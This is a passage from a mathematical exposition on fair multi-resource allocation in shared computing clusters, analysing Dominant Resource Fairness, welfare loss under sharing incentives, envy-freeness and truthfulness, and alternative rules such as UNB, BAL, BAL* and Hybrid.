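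$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{1+(n-1)\varepsilon}{m+(n-m)\varepsilon}.$$

When $n$ is large and $n\varepsilon$ stays at a constant $c$, this expression is close to $m(1+c)/(m+c)$. With two resources, that is 1.33 for $c=1$, 1.83 for $c=10$ and 1.98 for $c=100$. If $\varepsilon$ goes to zero while $n$ stays fixed, the price falls to 1. Treating zero demands as limits, as Lou and Luo do, therefore does not give a price of $m$ for EF with the original population.

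In these examples, the price of EF also takes many more users to get this high than the price of SI does. With two resources and $\varepsilon=1/\sqrt n$, the price of EF is 1.68 for 100 users and reaches 1.96 only at 10,000. The price of SI was already 1.96 with 100 users.

### Truthfulness

SI and EF rule out particular allocations, so it is unsurprising that they reduce welfare. SP rules out no allocations and only restricts how a user's allocation may change when the user's report changes. In their 2012 conference paper, Parkes and colleagues wrote that SP at first seems "almost orthogonal" to welfare maximisation. They had reason to expect a better result than for SI and EF, because truthful rules achieve optimal or nearly optimal welfare in some other cases, for which they cite Procaccia and Tennenholtz. *Approximate Mechanism Design Without Money* had argued that for some highly structured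 problems, accepting an approximately optimal solution is enough to make a rule truthful without payments. Parkes and colleagues stated the lower bound for SP without proof in the conference paper and published the proof in 2015.

A rule that favours specialists gives generalists a reason to pose as specialists. Suppose there are two resources, one specialist for each, and many generalists, who get nothing under a rule that maximises welfare for the reported demands. One generalist reports the CPU specialist's vector, $(1,\varepsilon)$. If the rule divides the CPUs equally between the two apparent CPU specialists, the liar receives almost half the CPUs and almost $\varepsilon/2$ of the memory. That bundle is worth almost $\varepsilon/2$ to a generalist, who would get nothing by telling the truth. To remove this incentive, a rule must give generalists more or specialists less. There are too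 many generalists for each to get more than a tiny share, so the specialists must get less.

This reasoning leads quickly to a proof for rules that give equal utility to users with identical reports. Take $m$ specialists with side demands of $\varepsilon$, and suppose that one of them had instead been a generalist. There would then be $n-m+1$ generalists with equal utilities, so each would have at most $1/(n-m+1)$. A truthful rule cannot let this user gain by posing as the specialist. The specialist's bundle must therefore contain at most $1/(n-m+1)$ of some resource, since otherwise it would be worth more than that to a generalist. A specialist needs at least $\varepsilon$ of every resource for each unit of utility, so its utility is at most

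$$\frac{1}{(n-m+1)\,\varepsilon}.$$

This is almost the same limit as under EF, and the rest of the calculation is the same.

However, a truthful rule need not treat identical users equally. For example, it could always give the first user on a list as much as that user can use. The short argument would fail if the rule gave priority to the specialists. Parkes and colleagues therefore show that every truthful rule, whichever users it prioritises, leaves some suitable group of specialists with little.

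A user is *favoured* if it holds more than $1/\sqrt n$ of every resource. At most $\sqrt n$ users can be favoured in any allocation, because more would together hold more than the whole supply. Start with $n$ generalists and divide them into $m$ buckets of $n/m$ users each, assuming $m$ divides $n$. A user in bucket $i$ may switch to being a specialist in resource $i$. Choosing one user from each bucket gives an *m-tuple*, and there are $(n/m)^m$ of them. An m-tuple is *bad* if at least one of its members is favoured after all $m$ of them have switched.

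Suppose the member from bucket $k$ is favoured after all the switches. That user must also have been favoured before its own switch, when the other $m-1$ members had switched and it was still a generalist. If it had not been favoured then, it would have held at most $1/\sqrt n$ of some resource, so its utility would have been at most $1/\sqrt n$. By posing as a specialist, it would have obtained more than $1/\sqrt n$ of every resource, which is worth more than $1/\sqrt n$ to a generalist, and under a truthful rule no user can gain by misreporting.

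This limits the number of bad m-tuples. Fix the $m-1$ members from the other buckets. Once they have switched, the rule's allocation is determined, and at most $\sqrt n$ users are favoured in it. Hence at most $\sqrt n$ users from bucket $k$ could be favoured after switching as well. There are $(n/m)^{m-1}$ ways to choose the other members and $m$ buckets from which the favoured member could come, so

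$$\text{number of bad m-tuples} \;\le\; m\sqrt n\left(\frac nm\right)^{m-1}.$$

Subtracting this from the total number of m-tuples leaves at least

$$\left(\frac nm\right)^{m-1}\sqrt n\left(\frac{\sqrt n}{m}-m\right),$$

which is positive when $n>m^4$. With two resources and 100 users, for example, there are 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs, and at most 1,000 of them are bad.

Take any m-tuple that is not bad. After its members switch, each holds at most $1/\sqrt n$ of some resource. As a specialist it needs at least $\varepsilon$ of that resource per unit of utility, so its utility is at most $1/(\varepsilon\sqrt n)$. The remaining generalists together produce at most 1. Comparing the resulting total with the same optimum as before gives

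$$\text{welfare ratio} \;\ge\; \frac{m}{1+(m-1)\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{m}{\varepsilon\sqrt n}}.$$

For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the second fraction approaches 1 as $n$ grows. Choosing a small enough $\varepsilon$ beforehand brings the first as close to $m$ as desired. The condition $n>m^4$ guarantees only that a suitable $m$-tuple exists, and a high ratio also requires a large $\varepsilon\sqrt n$. With two resources and 100 users, the lower bound is below 1 for every $\varepsilon$, so it gives no information about the loss.

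### How far the theorem vindicates DRF

Parkes and colleagues read their theorem as a defence of DRF. Each of SI, EF and SP looks like a minimal requirement, but a rule that meets just one of them has a worst-case ratio as bad as DRF's. Replacing equal dominant shares, which favour the worst-off user over total welfare, with another principle would therefore not improve the guarantee unless the new rule gave up all three properties.

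This defence justifies DRF's guarantee, but not its welfare loss for every population. In the original example with two users, DRF loses a twelfth of the welfare, and neither SI nor EF explains that loss.

The theorem also describes very large populations, though how large varies greatly among the three proofs. With two resources, the price of SI reaches 1.9 at 38 users, and the price of EF in the construction above reaches it at about 1,400. The lower bound for SP reaches 1.9 only at nearly 9 million users, even with the best choice of $\varepsilon$, largely because the proof allows for rules that favour some users over others. That number reflects a limit of the proof, and truthful rules may well lose as much with far fewer users.

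The theorem also depends on how utilities are compared between users. Parkes and colleagues derive the factor of $m$ for dominant shares and report that similar results hold for some modified utility functions. If welfare is instead measured by the number of finished tasks, the price of SI can rise to nearly $n$ even with one resource, because every SI rule, including DRF, limits a user with tiny tasks to $1/n$ of a resource that everyone needs.

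Bei and colleagues object to the measure. Every SI rule has a ratio of at most $m$, and the theorem shows that none can guarantee less as the number of users grows. The worst-case ratio is therefore the same for all SI rules, which in their view makes it "meaningless" for systems that must be fair. Lou and Luo repeat the criticism in their 2026 paper and add that the measure can hide differences in efficiency between fair rules.

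A comparison of three SI rules illustrates the problem. One gives every user exactly the utility of an equal split and leaves the remaining resources idle. Another is DRF. The third always selects the SI allocation with the highest welfare. For two resources and equal numbers of specialists in each, their welfare ratios are:

| Rule | Half the users are generalists | 98 of 100 users are generalists | Worst case over any number of users |
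|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, remainder idle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| DRF | 1.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| Best SI allocation | 1.33 | 1.96 | 2 |

When half the users are generalists, the best SI allocation produces 50% more welfare than the equal split, but both have a worst-case ratio of $m$. DRF has the same ratio, and so does a dictatorship that gives one user everything it can use and, if all demands are positive, gives everyone else nothing. The dictatorship is truthful and Pareto optimal, and its welfare is always 1.

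The objection is weaker against the SP part of the theorem. SP does not rule out any allocation, so an operator who knew the true demands could choose the welfare optimum without violating SP. The ratio then measures the welfare lost because the operator must rely on users' reports. But the welfare optimum itself may violate SI or EF, which is why Bei and colleagues introduced the fair-ratio.

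## Comparing a rule with the best fair allocation

The 2026 journal version of Bei and colleagues' paper keeps the fair-ratio, a rule's worst-case shortfall from the fair optimum, as its benchmark. For a rule that satisfies SI and EF, the fair-ratio is at least 1, because the rule's own allocation is one of the fair ones. It is at most $m$, as is the welfare ratio of every SI rule.

For any given users, a rule's welfare ratio is the price of fairness multiplied by the rule's shortfall factor relative to the fair optimum. Under an SI rule this ratio is at most $m$, so the shortfall factor must be small when the price of fairness is high. With two resources and a price of 1.9, for example, the shortfall factor is at most 2/1.9, or about 1.05. Under DRF with two resources, each factor can approach 2, but never for the same users. Multiplying the two worst cases would give 4, twice the largest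 possible welfare ratio.

### Two populations with almost the same loss

Two populations of 100 users, both sharing CPU and memory, show how different the causes of a loss can be. One is the familiar mix of two specialists and 98 generalists. The other comes from the construction that Bei and colleagues use to find DRF's fair-ratio. With CPU written first, its users are:

- 90 users with demands (1, 0.01), who need almost only CPU;
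- nine users with demands (0.99, 1), who need memory and nearly as much CPU;
- one memory specialist with demands (0.005, 1).

In this second population the load on CPU is 98.915, so DRF gives everyone a dominant share of 1/98.915. CPU runs out while 89% of the memory is idle. The memory specialist could use that memory with almost no CPU, but DRF cannot raise one user's dominant share without raising everyone's.

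SI and EF allow unequal shares. Suppose the other 99 users each get a dominant share of 1/100 and the specialist gets 0.901. This uses all the memory and gives a welfare of 1.891. Nobody envies the specialist, because the specialist's bundle contains less than 0.005 of the CPUs. The nine other memory users each hold 0.0099 of the CPUs and need CPU almost as much as memory, so the specialist's bundle would be worth less to them than their own. A little CPU remains, and giving it to the 90 CPU users raises welfare to the fair optimum of 1.897.

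| | 2 specialists, 98 generalists | 90 CPU users, 10 memory users |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare optimum | 2 | 1.985 |
| Fair optimum | 1.02 | 1.897 |
| Welfare under DRF | 1.01 | 1.011 |
| Price of fairness | 1.96 | 1.05 |
| Fair optimum ÷ DRF | 1.01 | 1.88 |
| Welfare optimum ÷ DRF | 1.98 | 1.96 |

Judged by the welfare ratio alone, DRF does about equally badly in both populations. With the generalists, it loses 0.99 units of welfare, but any allocation satisfying SI and EF must lose at least 0.98. With the CPU and memory users, DRF loses 0.974 units, of which only 0.088 is unavoidable under SI and EF. The other 0.886 comes from DRF's requirement that dominant shares be equal.

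### DRF's fair-ratio with two resources

How large DRF's own shortfall can be depends on how evenly the users' dominant resources are split. Call resource 1 the one that is dominant for the larger group of users, and let the minority share $\alpha$ be the fraction of users in the smaller group, so $0<\alpha\le 1/2$. Users with demands (1, 1) count towards the larger group. Among populations with minority share $\alpha$, Bei and colleagues prove that DRF's fair-ratio is exactly

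$$2-\alpha.$$

Li, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Multi-resource Fair Allocation with Bounded Number of Tasks in Cloud Computing Systems*, had already analysed a version of DRF for users with a limited number of tasks. Their analysis implies a fair-ratio of 2 for DRF with two resources, which is the limit of the formula as $\alpha$ approaches 0.

The formula also covers clusters with other resources, such as bandwidth, as long as no user's normalised demand for any of them exceeds that user's normalised demand for either of the main two. The other resources then never run out first. Bei and colleagues consider this the most important case in practice because most commercial cloud services work with CPU and memory.

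For the upper bound, let $W$ be the total welfare under DRF. Every user then has a dominant share of $W/n$, and SI implies $W\ge 1$. Suppose resource 1 runs out. The majority hold $(1-\alpha)W$ of it and the minority hold the remaining $1-(1-\alpha)W$.

Now take any other SI allocation. It may cut each minority user's dominant share from $W/n$ to $1/n$, but no further. The minority therefore still hold at least a fraction $1/W$ of what they held before, which is $1/W-(1-\alpha)$ of resource 1. At most $2-\alpha-1/W$ is left for the majority, and since resource 1 is their dominant resource, this is also a limit on their total utility. The minority's total utility is at most 1, the whole supply of resource 2. Adding the two limits and dividing by $W$ gives

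$$\frac{\text{fair optimum}}{\text{welfare under DRF}}\le\frac{3-\alpha}{W}-\frac{1}{W^2}.$$

The right-hand side falls as $W$ rises from 1, so its largest value is $2-\alpha$, at $W=1$. If resource 2 runs out instead, the same argument with the groups swapped gives a limit of $1+\alpha$, which is no larger than $2-\alpha$ because $\alpha$ is at most 1/2.

The proof uses SI but never EF. DRF's worst shortfall from the best SI allocation is therefore also $2-\alpha$.

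The population that reaches the bound generalises the 90 CPU users and 10 memory users above. With $\varepsilon=1/n$, it has $(1-\alpha)n$ users with demands $(1,\varepsilon)$, one user with demands $(\varepsilon/2,1)$, and $\alpha n-1$ users with demands $(1-\varepsilon,1)$. The load on resource 1 is at least $n-2$, so welfare under DRF is at most $n/(n-2)$, which tends to 1 as $n$ grows.

Give everyone except the special user a dominant share of $1/n$, and give the special user all the resource 2 that remains. That user's share is

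$$(1-\alpha)\left(1-\frac1n\right)+\frac1n,$$

and total welfare is at least $2-\alpha-1/n$. The special user holds at most $1/(2n)$ of resource 1, too little for anyone else to envy. As $n$ grows, the ratio of this welfare to DRF's tends to $2-\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.1$, where the limit is 1.9, the ratio is already 1.88 with 100 users.

**Why a small minority is worst.** In this population, SI uses up nearly all of resource 1. The minority's guaranteed shares take $\alpha$ of resource 2, and the majority need hardly any of it, so about $1-\alpha$ remains. This remainder grows as the minority shrinks. A fair allocation can turn all of it into welfare by giving it to the one user who needs almost no resource 1, while DRF leaves it idle. If the minority's resource runs out instead, the leftover is of the majority's resource. The majority's guaranteed shares already take $1-\alpha$ of that resource,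 so at most $\alpha$ can be left idle.

The formula gives a worst case of 1.5 when the groups are equal and 1.9 when the minority is a tenth of the users. A small minority makes a large shortfall possible but not certain. For example, the population of 98 generalists and two specialists has a minority share of 0.01, because the convention for ties puts the generalists and one specialist in the larger group. Yet its fair optimum is only 1% above DRF, because the guaranteed shares use 99% of both resources and leave almost nothing to redistribute. If there is no minority, all users have the same dominant resource and SI requires every dominant share to be exactly $1/n$, so no SI rule has any shortfall.

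If the special user needed none of resource 1 instead of a tiny amount, the extension of DRF to zero demands would remove most of the shortfall.

The extreme case is a minority of one, such as the single CPU specialist among 99 memory specialists. A fair allocation can give that user nearly all the CPUs and divide nearly all the memory equally among the rest. Fairness therefore reduces total welfare by almost nothing, and nearly all the loss comes from requiring equal dominant shares.

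With $m$ resources, the same idea needs one specialist for each of $m-1$ resources and $n-m+1$ specialists in the remaining one. The fair optimum approaches $m$ and DRF produces $n/(n-m+1)$, for a ratio of

$$\frac{m(n-m+1)}{n}.$$

For $n\ge 2m-1$, this equals DRF's worst possible welfare ratio, so DRF's worst-case score is the same against the welfare optimum as against the fair optimum. The new benchmark is useful because other fair rules can score better than DRF under it, as several do with two resources.

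DRF's fair-ratio depends on $\alpha$, while that of the equal-split rule that leaves the remainder idle does not. This equal-split rule always has welfare 1. If both groups consist of near-pure specialists, the fair optimum is close to 2 at any value of $\alpha$, so the rule's fair-ratio is 2 throughout. DRF also has a fair-ratio of 2 over all populations, but its fair-ratio falls to 1.5 as the groups become equal.

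### Finding the fair optimum

Searching all SI and EF allocations directly would be awkward because envy-freeness adds a condition for every pair of users. Lou and Luo show that with two resources, only two unknowns are needed. Users whose dominant resource is resource 1 have demands $(1,a_i)$, and the others have demands $(b_j,1)$.

Start by giving every user a dominant share of $1/n$. In the group that mainly needs resource 1, user $i$ now holds $a_i/n$ of resource 2. Raise the smallest of these holdings together until they reach a common level $p$, and leave anyone who already holds more than $p$ alone. Each user's holding of resource 1 rises in proportion. Then do the same in the other group, raising the smallest holdings of resource 1 to a level $q$. Lou and Luo call $p$ and $q$ *water levels*, since the lowest places fill first. The resulting dominant shares are

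$$x_i=\max\left(\frac1n,\frac{p}{a_i}\right),\qquad y_j=\max\left(\frac1n,\frac{q}{b_j}\right),\qquad 0\le p,q\le\frac1n.$$

Every feasible allocation of this form is fair. It satisfies SI because nobody has less than $1/n$. Within a group, any user raised above $1/n$ holds the group's smallest amount of the non-dominant resource, so nobody else in the group would get more from that bundle than from their own. Users in different groups don't envy each other either, because everyone holds at least $1/n$ of their own dominant resource and nobody in the other group holds more than $1/n$ of it.

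No other fair allocation can do better. If two users in the first group have $a_1\le a_2$, user 1 would get utility $x_2$ from user 2's bundle, so EF requires $x_1\ge x_2$. For user 2, resource 2 limits the value of user 1's bundle, so EF also requires $a_1x_1\le a_2x_2$. The user who needs less of resource 2 can therefore have more utility, but cannot hold more of resource 2.

Within these limits, a given total utility takes the least resource 2 when the users with the smallest $a_i$ are favoured until their holdings match the next user's. Raising the water level does this. Any fair allocation can therefore be replaced by one with two water levels that gives each group the same total utility, uses the same amount of that group's dominant resource, and uses no more of the other resource.

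It remains to choose $p$ and $q$. Suppose that $k$ users in the first group and $\ell$ in the second are above $1/n$. Let $U$ be the sum of $1/a_i$ over those $k$ users and $V$ the sum of $1/b_j$ over those $\ell$. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the amounts of each resource left after everyone else has received a dominant share of $1/n$. The problem is then

$$\max_{p,q}\; Up+Vq+\frac{n-k-\ell}{n}\quad\text{subject to}\quad Up+\ell q\le c_1,\quad kp+Vq\le c_2.$$

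This program is valid while the same users stay above $1/n$. Another user joins them when $p$ reaches $a_i/n$ or $q$ reaches $b_j/n$, which changes the coefficients. Users with the smallest non-dominant demands join first, so each extra unit of a group's utility uses at least as much of the other resource as the previous unit. The problem is therefore convex in the groups' total utilities. If the solution of one such program lies strictly between the points where users join, it is the fair optimum across all cases.

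### A worked example

Lou and Luo give an example with three users whose demands are (1, 2/5), (1, 1/5) and (1/5, 1). The welfare optimum gives nothing to user 1, who needs the same amount of resource 1 as user 2 but twice as much of resource 2. Users 2 and 3 each get a dominant share of 5/6, for a total of 5/3.

For the fair optimum, first give everyone 1/3. This leaves 4/15 of resource 1 and 7/15 of resource 2. User 1 holds 2/15 of resource 2 and user 2 holds 1/15, so only user 2 rises while $p$ is between 1/15 and 2/15. User 3 is alone in the other group. The dominant shares are 1/3, $5p$ and $5q$, and the supply constraints are

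$$\frac13+5p+q\le1,\qquad \frac{2}{15}+p+5q\le1.$$

Both hold with equality at $p=37/360$ and $q=11/72$. This value of $p$, about 0.103, lies between 1/15 and 2/15, as required. The dominant shares are 24/72, 37/72 and 55/72, so the fair optimum is 29/18, or about 1.611.

The welfare optimum is 1/18 higher than the fair optimum. At the welfare optimum, an extra unit of either resource adds 5/6 to welfare. Giving user 1 a unit of dominant share uses 7/5 units of resources in total, which would produce 7/6 elsewhere. Each unit for user 1 therefore lowers welfare by 1/6, and guaranteeing user 1 a dominant share of 1/3 lowers it by 1/18. DRF produces 15/11, or about 1.364, which is 0.303 below the welfare optimum. Of that loss, 0.056 comes from SI and 0.247 from equalizing dominant shares. The price of fairness is 30/29, and welfare at the fair optimum is 319/270, or about 1.181, times DRF's.

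Once SI holds, EF does not lower total welfare further here, but it does if user 1's demands change slightly to (1, 1/4). With SI alone, the best allocation then gives user 1 a share of 1/3 and user 2 a share of about 0.503. User 1 would envy user 2, whose bundle includes about 0.101 of resource 2, enough to give user 1 a share of 0.403. In the fair optimum, the water level passes 1/12, the amount of resource 2 that user 1 holds under SI alone, and from there both users' shares rise with it. They reach 16/43 and 20/43, and user 3 gets 35/43. Total welfare is 71/43, or about 1.651, compared with 1.653 under the best SI allocation.

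### When the fair optimum is the right comparison

Bei and colleagues justify the fair-ratio by arguing that fairness is often a hard constraint. This argument is most convincing when the users own the machines, as in Parkes and colleagues' example of federated clouds, where several organisations contribute resources to a common pool. If every user contributes an equal amount, SI means that nobody would do better by withdrawing.

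The example of two specialists and 98 generalists shows what happens when a pooled cluster ignores this condition. The welfare optimum gives the generalists nothing, so they would do better by leaving with their 98% of the machines. The two groups would then produce 1.02 in total, the same as the fair optimum. Since the group could never have reached the welfare optimum of 2, it makes little sense to blame a sharing rule for missing it.

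EF cannot be defended this way, because an envious user cannot leave with somebody else's bundle. Requiring EF does not change DRF's fair-ratio with two resources, but it could change another rule's score.

The argument is also weaker when one company owns the whole cluster and its departments are the users. The company can give some departments less than an equal split, and it may want to know how much welfare it loses by not doing so. For the population with 98 generalists, DRF is within 1% of the fair optimum, but this figure leaves out the almost half of the available welfare that the company loses by requiring SI. Parkes and colleagues' comparison with the unconstrained optimum includes that loss.

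Another weakness of the fair-ratio is that stricter fairness conditions can only improve a rule's score, as long as the rule meets them. If fairness meant equal dominant shares, DRF would be the fair optimum for every population and its fair-ratio would be 1, even though no user's allocation had changed. A fair-ratio is therefore informative only if each fairness condition is well justified.

A company that is free to change both the conditions and the rule can recover welfare lost to the price of fairness only by relaxing SI or EF. It can recover welfare lost to the other factor by changing the rule. With the 90 CPU users and 10 memory users, a different rule could recover up to 0.886 of a unit of welfare while still guaranteeing every user the utility of an equal split.

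## Rules for two resources that recover much of the loss

For the 90 CPU users and 10 memory users, the fair optimum exceeds DRF's welfare by 0.886. A rule that Bei and colleagues call UNB recovers 0.880 of this difference and still satisfies SI, EF, PO and SP. UNB is one of several two-step rules for two resources. Step 1 gives every user a dominant share of 1/n, which guarantees SI. Step 2 hands out what remains until one resource runs out, which guarantees PO.

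Within each of the two groups, step 2 raises a water level, as in the construction of the fair optimum, so the allocation stays envy-free. The rules can therefore differ only in how they divide the growth between the groups. Resource 1 is again the majority's dominant resource, and α is the minority share. Let $\Delta S_1$ and $\Delta S_2$ be the total dominant share that step 2 adds to the majority and to the minority. Lou and Luo call their ratio the *speed*:

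$$\theta=\frac{\Delta S_1}{\Delta S_2}.$$

The fair optimum is the outcome of step 2 at some speed. Take three users with demands (1, 2/5), (1, 1/5) and (1/5, 1). Step 1 leaves 4/15 of resource 1 and 7/15 of resource 2. To reach the fair optimum, step 2 adds 13/72 to user 2 and 31/72 to user 3, so the speed is 13/31, or about 0.42, and the welfare is 29/18, or about 1.611. DRF also fits the two-step description, except that it raises every user equally and ignores the order of the water levels. Its speed is therefore $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, which is 2 here, and its welfare is 15/11, or about 1.364.

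A rule can't just pick the best speed, because that speed depends on what users report and they could manipulate it. But users can't gain by manipulating α, because the rules never give anyone more than 1/n of a non-dominant resource. A user who claimed the wrong dominant resource would get at most 1/n of the right one, which honest reporting already guarantees. A rule can therefore let the speed depend on α without giving anyone a reason to switch groups.

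### UNB: raising only the minority

UNB sets the speed to zero, so majority users stay at 1/n and all the growth goes to the minority. Bei and colleagues designed it for populations with a small minority, where DRF's fair-ratio is highest.

In the three-user example, only user 3's allocation increases. User 3 takes the remaining 7/15 of resource 2, which raises its dominant share to 4/5, and 13/75 of resource 1 stays unused. Total welfare is 22/15, or about 1.467.

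UNB is truthful. A majority user always gets exactly 1/n, so it cannot gain by lying. If a minority user gained by lying, it would have to end up with more than 1/n, and would then hold the smallest amount of resource 1 in its group. That amount would be larger than before the lie, so the group's water level would have risen and no other user would have lost anything. The honest allocation would then not have been Pareto optimal, which is a contradiction.

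UNB's loss depends on which resource runs out. If resource 1 runs out, UNB reaches the fair optimum. Moving a unit of resource 1 to the majority would add one unit of welfare, but the minority would lose at least as much, because its members need at most one unit of resource 1 per unit of utility.

If resource 2 runs out, no fair allocation can give the minority more than UNB does, since the majority holds only the amount of resource 2 that SI guarantees it. The majority could gain, but only from $1-\alpha$ to at most 1. Writing $S_2$ for the minority's total utility, which is at least α, we get

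$$\frac{\text{fair optimum}}{\text{welfare under UNB}}\le\frac{1+S_2}{1-\alpha+S_2}\le 1+\alpha.$$

This limit is exact as the number of users grows, so UNB's fair-ratio is $1+\alpha$, or 3/2 at worst. The following population of 100 users, with α = 0.4, comes close to the limit:

- 59 majority users with demands (1, 0.99);
- one majority user with demands (1, 0.01);
- 40 minority users with demands (0.01, 1).

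Step 1 leaves 0.396 of resource 1 but only 0.016 of resource 2. UNB can then raise only minority users' utility, and each unit of that utility needs a full unit of resource 2, so UNB's welfare is 1.016, about the same as DRF's. A fair allocation can instead give nearly all the spare resource 1 to the majority user who needs almost no resource 2. The best fair allocation has a welfare of 1.408, 1.39 times UNB's.

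### BAL: raising both groups

In the population of 60 and 40 users, the spare capacity is almost all in resource 1, so the majority should receive most of the growth. BAL, the second rule of Bei and colleagues, takes account of this. If step 1 leaves $R_1$ of resource 1 and $R_2$ of resource 2, its speed is

$$\theta=\frac{R_1}{R_2}.$$

For the three users, the speed is 4/7. User 2 gains 16/81 and user 3 gains 28/81, at which point resource 1 runs out. Total welfare is 125/81, or about 1.543.

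BAL's fair-ratio is $(4-2\alpha)/(3-\alpha)$. To derive it, suppose resource 1 runs out; the other case works the same way. The majority has then gained at least as much as in the fair optimum, because giving it more resource 1 would reduce the minority's gain by more than it would increase the majority's. The minority has gained at least half of what it gains in the fair optimum. This follows directly if step 2 added at least $R_2/2$ to the minority. If it added less, then the majority took less than half of $R_1$ because the speed is fixed, so the minority used more than half. Water-filling serves the users who need the least resource 1 first, so even all of $R_1$ could not have more than doubled the minority's gain.

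The minority's gain in the fair optimum is at most $1-\alpha$, so the ratio is at most

$$\frac{1+(1-\alpha)}{1+(1-\alpha)/2}=\frac{4-2\alpha}{3-\alpha}.$$

This expression is 6/5 when the groups are equal and approaches 4/3 as the minority shrinks.

To show that the bound is exact, Bei and colleagues use a population in which majority users need almost no resource 2. All but one of the minority users need nearly as much resource 1 as resource 2. The remaining minority user needs only $1/(n(1-\alpha))$ of resource 1 per unit of utility. Step 1 leaves about $1/n$ of resource 1 and $1-\alpha$ of resource 2, so this user could turn nearly all the spare resource 2 into welfare using the spare resource 1. But BAL gives half of the spare resource 1 to the majority, where it adds almost no welfare, and this user gets only half of the spare resource 2.

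### How a user can manipulate BAL

BAL satisfies SI, EF and PO but not SP. Bei and colleagues show the SP failure with two users whose demands are (1, 1/2) and (1/4, 1). After step 1, 3/8 of resource 1 and 1/4 of resource 2 remain, so the speed is 3/2. Step 2 adds 3/14 to user 1's dominant share and 1/7 to user 2's, which uses up resource 2. User 2 ends with a dominant share of 9/14, or about 0.643.

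Now suppose user 2 claims to need twice as much of resource 1 as it does, reporting (1/2, 1). Step 1 then gives user 2 more of resource 1 and leaves only 1/4 of each resource, so the speed falls to 1. Both users end with a dominant share of 2/3. User 2 gains, although it now holds more of resource 1 than it can use, and user 1's dominant share falls from 5/7 to 2/3.

| | Honest report | User 2 reports (1/2, 1) |
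|---|---|---|
| Left after step 1 | 3/8 and 1/4 | 1/4 and 1/4 |
| Speed under BAL | 3/2 | 1 |
| User 1's utility | 5/7 ≈ 0.714 | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 |
| User 2's true utility | 9/14 ≈ 0.643 | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 |

### BAL*: removing the incentive to lie

BAL* changes only the formula for the speed. Before computing it, the rule adds back to each residual the smallest amount that any user took of that resource as a non-dominant resource in step 1. If the majority has demands $(1,a_i)$ and the minority has demands $(b_j,1)$, the adjusted residuals are

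$$R_1^*=R_1+\frac1n\min_j b_j,\qquad R_2^*=R_2+\frac1n\min_i a_i,$$

and the speed is $R_1^*/R_2^*$. The user with the smallest non-dominant demand in a group can no longer affect the speed by overstating that demand slightly. The overstatement matters only once it exceeds the second-smallest demand in the group.

In the two-user example, each group has one member. Both adjusted residuals are 1/2 no matter what the users report, so the speed is always 1 and user 2 gets 2/3 without lying.

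Larger overstatements still change the speed, but Bei and colleagues prove that they don't benefit the liar. Suppose a majority user gains by lying. Its group's water level must have risen, so the rest of the majority loses nothing and the minority must lose. The speed has therefore risen, which means that the lie has lowered $R_2^*$ by some amount δ. For the liar to gain, the majority must take at least δ more of the resource that ran out under the honest report, which lowers the minority's growth by at least δ. But under the speed formula, $\Delta S_2/R_2^*$ equals $\Delta S_1/R_1^*$. Since $\Delta S_1/R_1^*$ has risen, $\Delta S_2/R_2^*$ must have risen too, so the minority's growth has fallen by less than δ, which is a contradiction.

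The repair loses little welfare in the worst case. BAL*'s fair-ratio is at least BAL's and at most $(4-2\alpha)/(3-\alpha-1/n)$, so the two ratios converge as the number of users grows. For the three users, the adjusted residuals are 1/3 and 8/15, the speed is 5/8, and total welfare is 151/99 (about 1.525), compared with 1.543 under BAL.

With very few users, the adjustment can remove the whole advantage over DRF. If there are only two users and their dominant resources differ, BAL* raises both at the same rate, so it gives the same allocation as DRF. In the original two-user cluster it produces 4/3, although the fair optimum is 16/11.

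### Hybrid: choosing between UNB and BAL*

UNB's fair-ratio rises with α, while BAL*'s falls. The two ratios are equal when $1+\alpha=(4-2\alpha)/(3-\alpha)$, which simplifies to $\alpha^2-4\alpha+1=0$ and gives $\alpha=2-\sqrt3$, or about 0.268. The Hybrid rule uses UNB up to that point and BAL* above it, for a fair-ratio of $3-\sqrt3$, or about 1.268. It is truthful because both component rules are and because no one can gain by changing α.

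In the population of 90 and 10 users, α is 0.1 and Hybrid applies UNB, which produces 1.891, while BAL* would produce 1.637. In the population of 60 and 40 users, Hybrid applies BAL*, which produces 1.328, while UNB would produce 1.016.

For a finite number of users, Bei and colleagues set the switch at $2-\sqrt3+1/(2n)$, and their guarantee rises by the same $1/(2n)$. With three users, the switch is at about 0.43, so Hybrid applies UNB to the three-user example, where α is 1/3, even though BAL* would produce more.

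### Speeds that depend on α and the residuals

Hybrid switches between two speeds when α crosses a threshold. In September 2026, Lou and Luo replaced this switch with a general framework, Adaptive-Speed Fairness (ASF), which allows any speed that is a positive function Θ of α, $R_1^*$ and $R_2^*$. An ASF rule computes the speed once, after step 1, and keeps it fixed during step 2. BAL* uses $\Theta=\rho$, where $\rho=R_1^*/R_2^*$, and UNB is the limiting case of zero speed.

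Every such rule satisfies SI, EF and PO, but SP requires that the speed not react too strongly to a lie. Lou and Luo give a sufficient condition. The speed must never fall when $R_1^*$ rises or rise when $R_2^*$ rises. It must also satisfy a limit that depends on how much users need of their non-dominant resource. Let $\bar a$ be the average of the majority's demands for resource 2, calculated with the smallest one replaced by 1, and let $\bar b$ be the corresponding average of the minority's demands for resource 1. If a majority user's lie lowers $R_2^*$ by δ and so changes the speed from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, the condition is

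$$\frac{\theta'}{\theta}\le\frac{1+\delta/(\bar a R_1^*)}{1-\kappa\delta/R_2^*},\qquad \kappa=\min\left(\frac{1}{\bar a\,\bar b},\,2\right),$$

whenever $\kappa\delta<R_2^*$. A similar inequality covers lies by minority users.

The right-hand side comes from what a profitable lie would require. The liar and at least one other majority user would each have to end up with more than δ extra of resource 2. Majority users need little enough of resource 2 that this would raise the group's total dominant share by more than $\delta/\bar a$.

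If resource 2 ran out under the honest report, the minority would lose more than 2δ. If resource 1 ran out instead, the minority would lose more than $\delta/(\bar a\,\bar b)$. Either way, it would lose more than κδ. The ratio of the two groups' growth would therefore have to rise by more than the factor on the right. If the speed never rises that much, the liar can't benefit from the lie.

BAL* more than satisfies the condition, since its speed rises only by the factor $1/(1-\delta/R_2^*)$ and κ is at least 1. The condition leaves some freedom, which Lou and Luo use in two ways.

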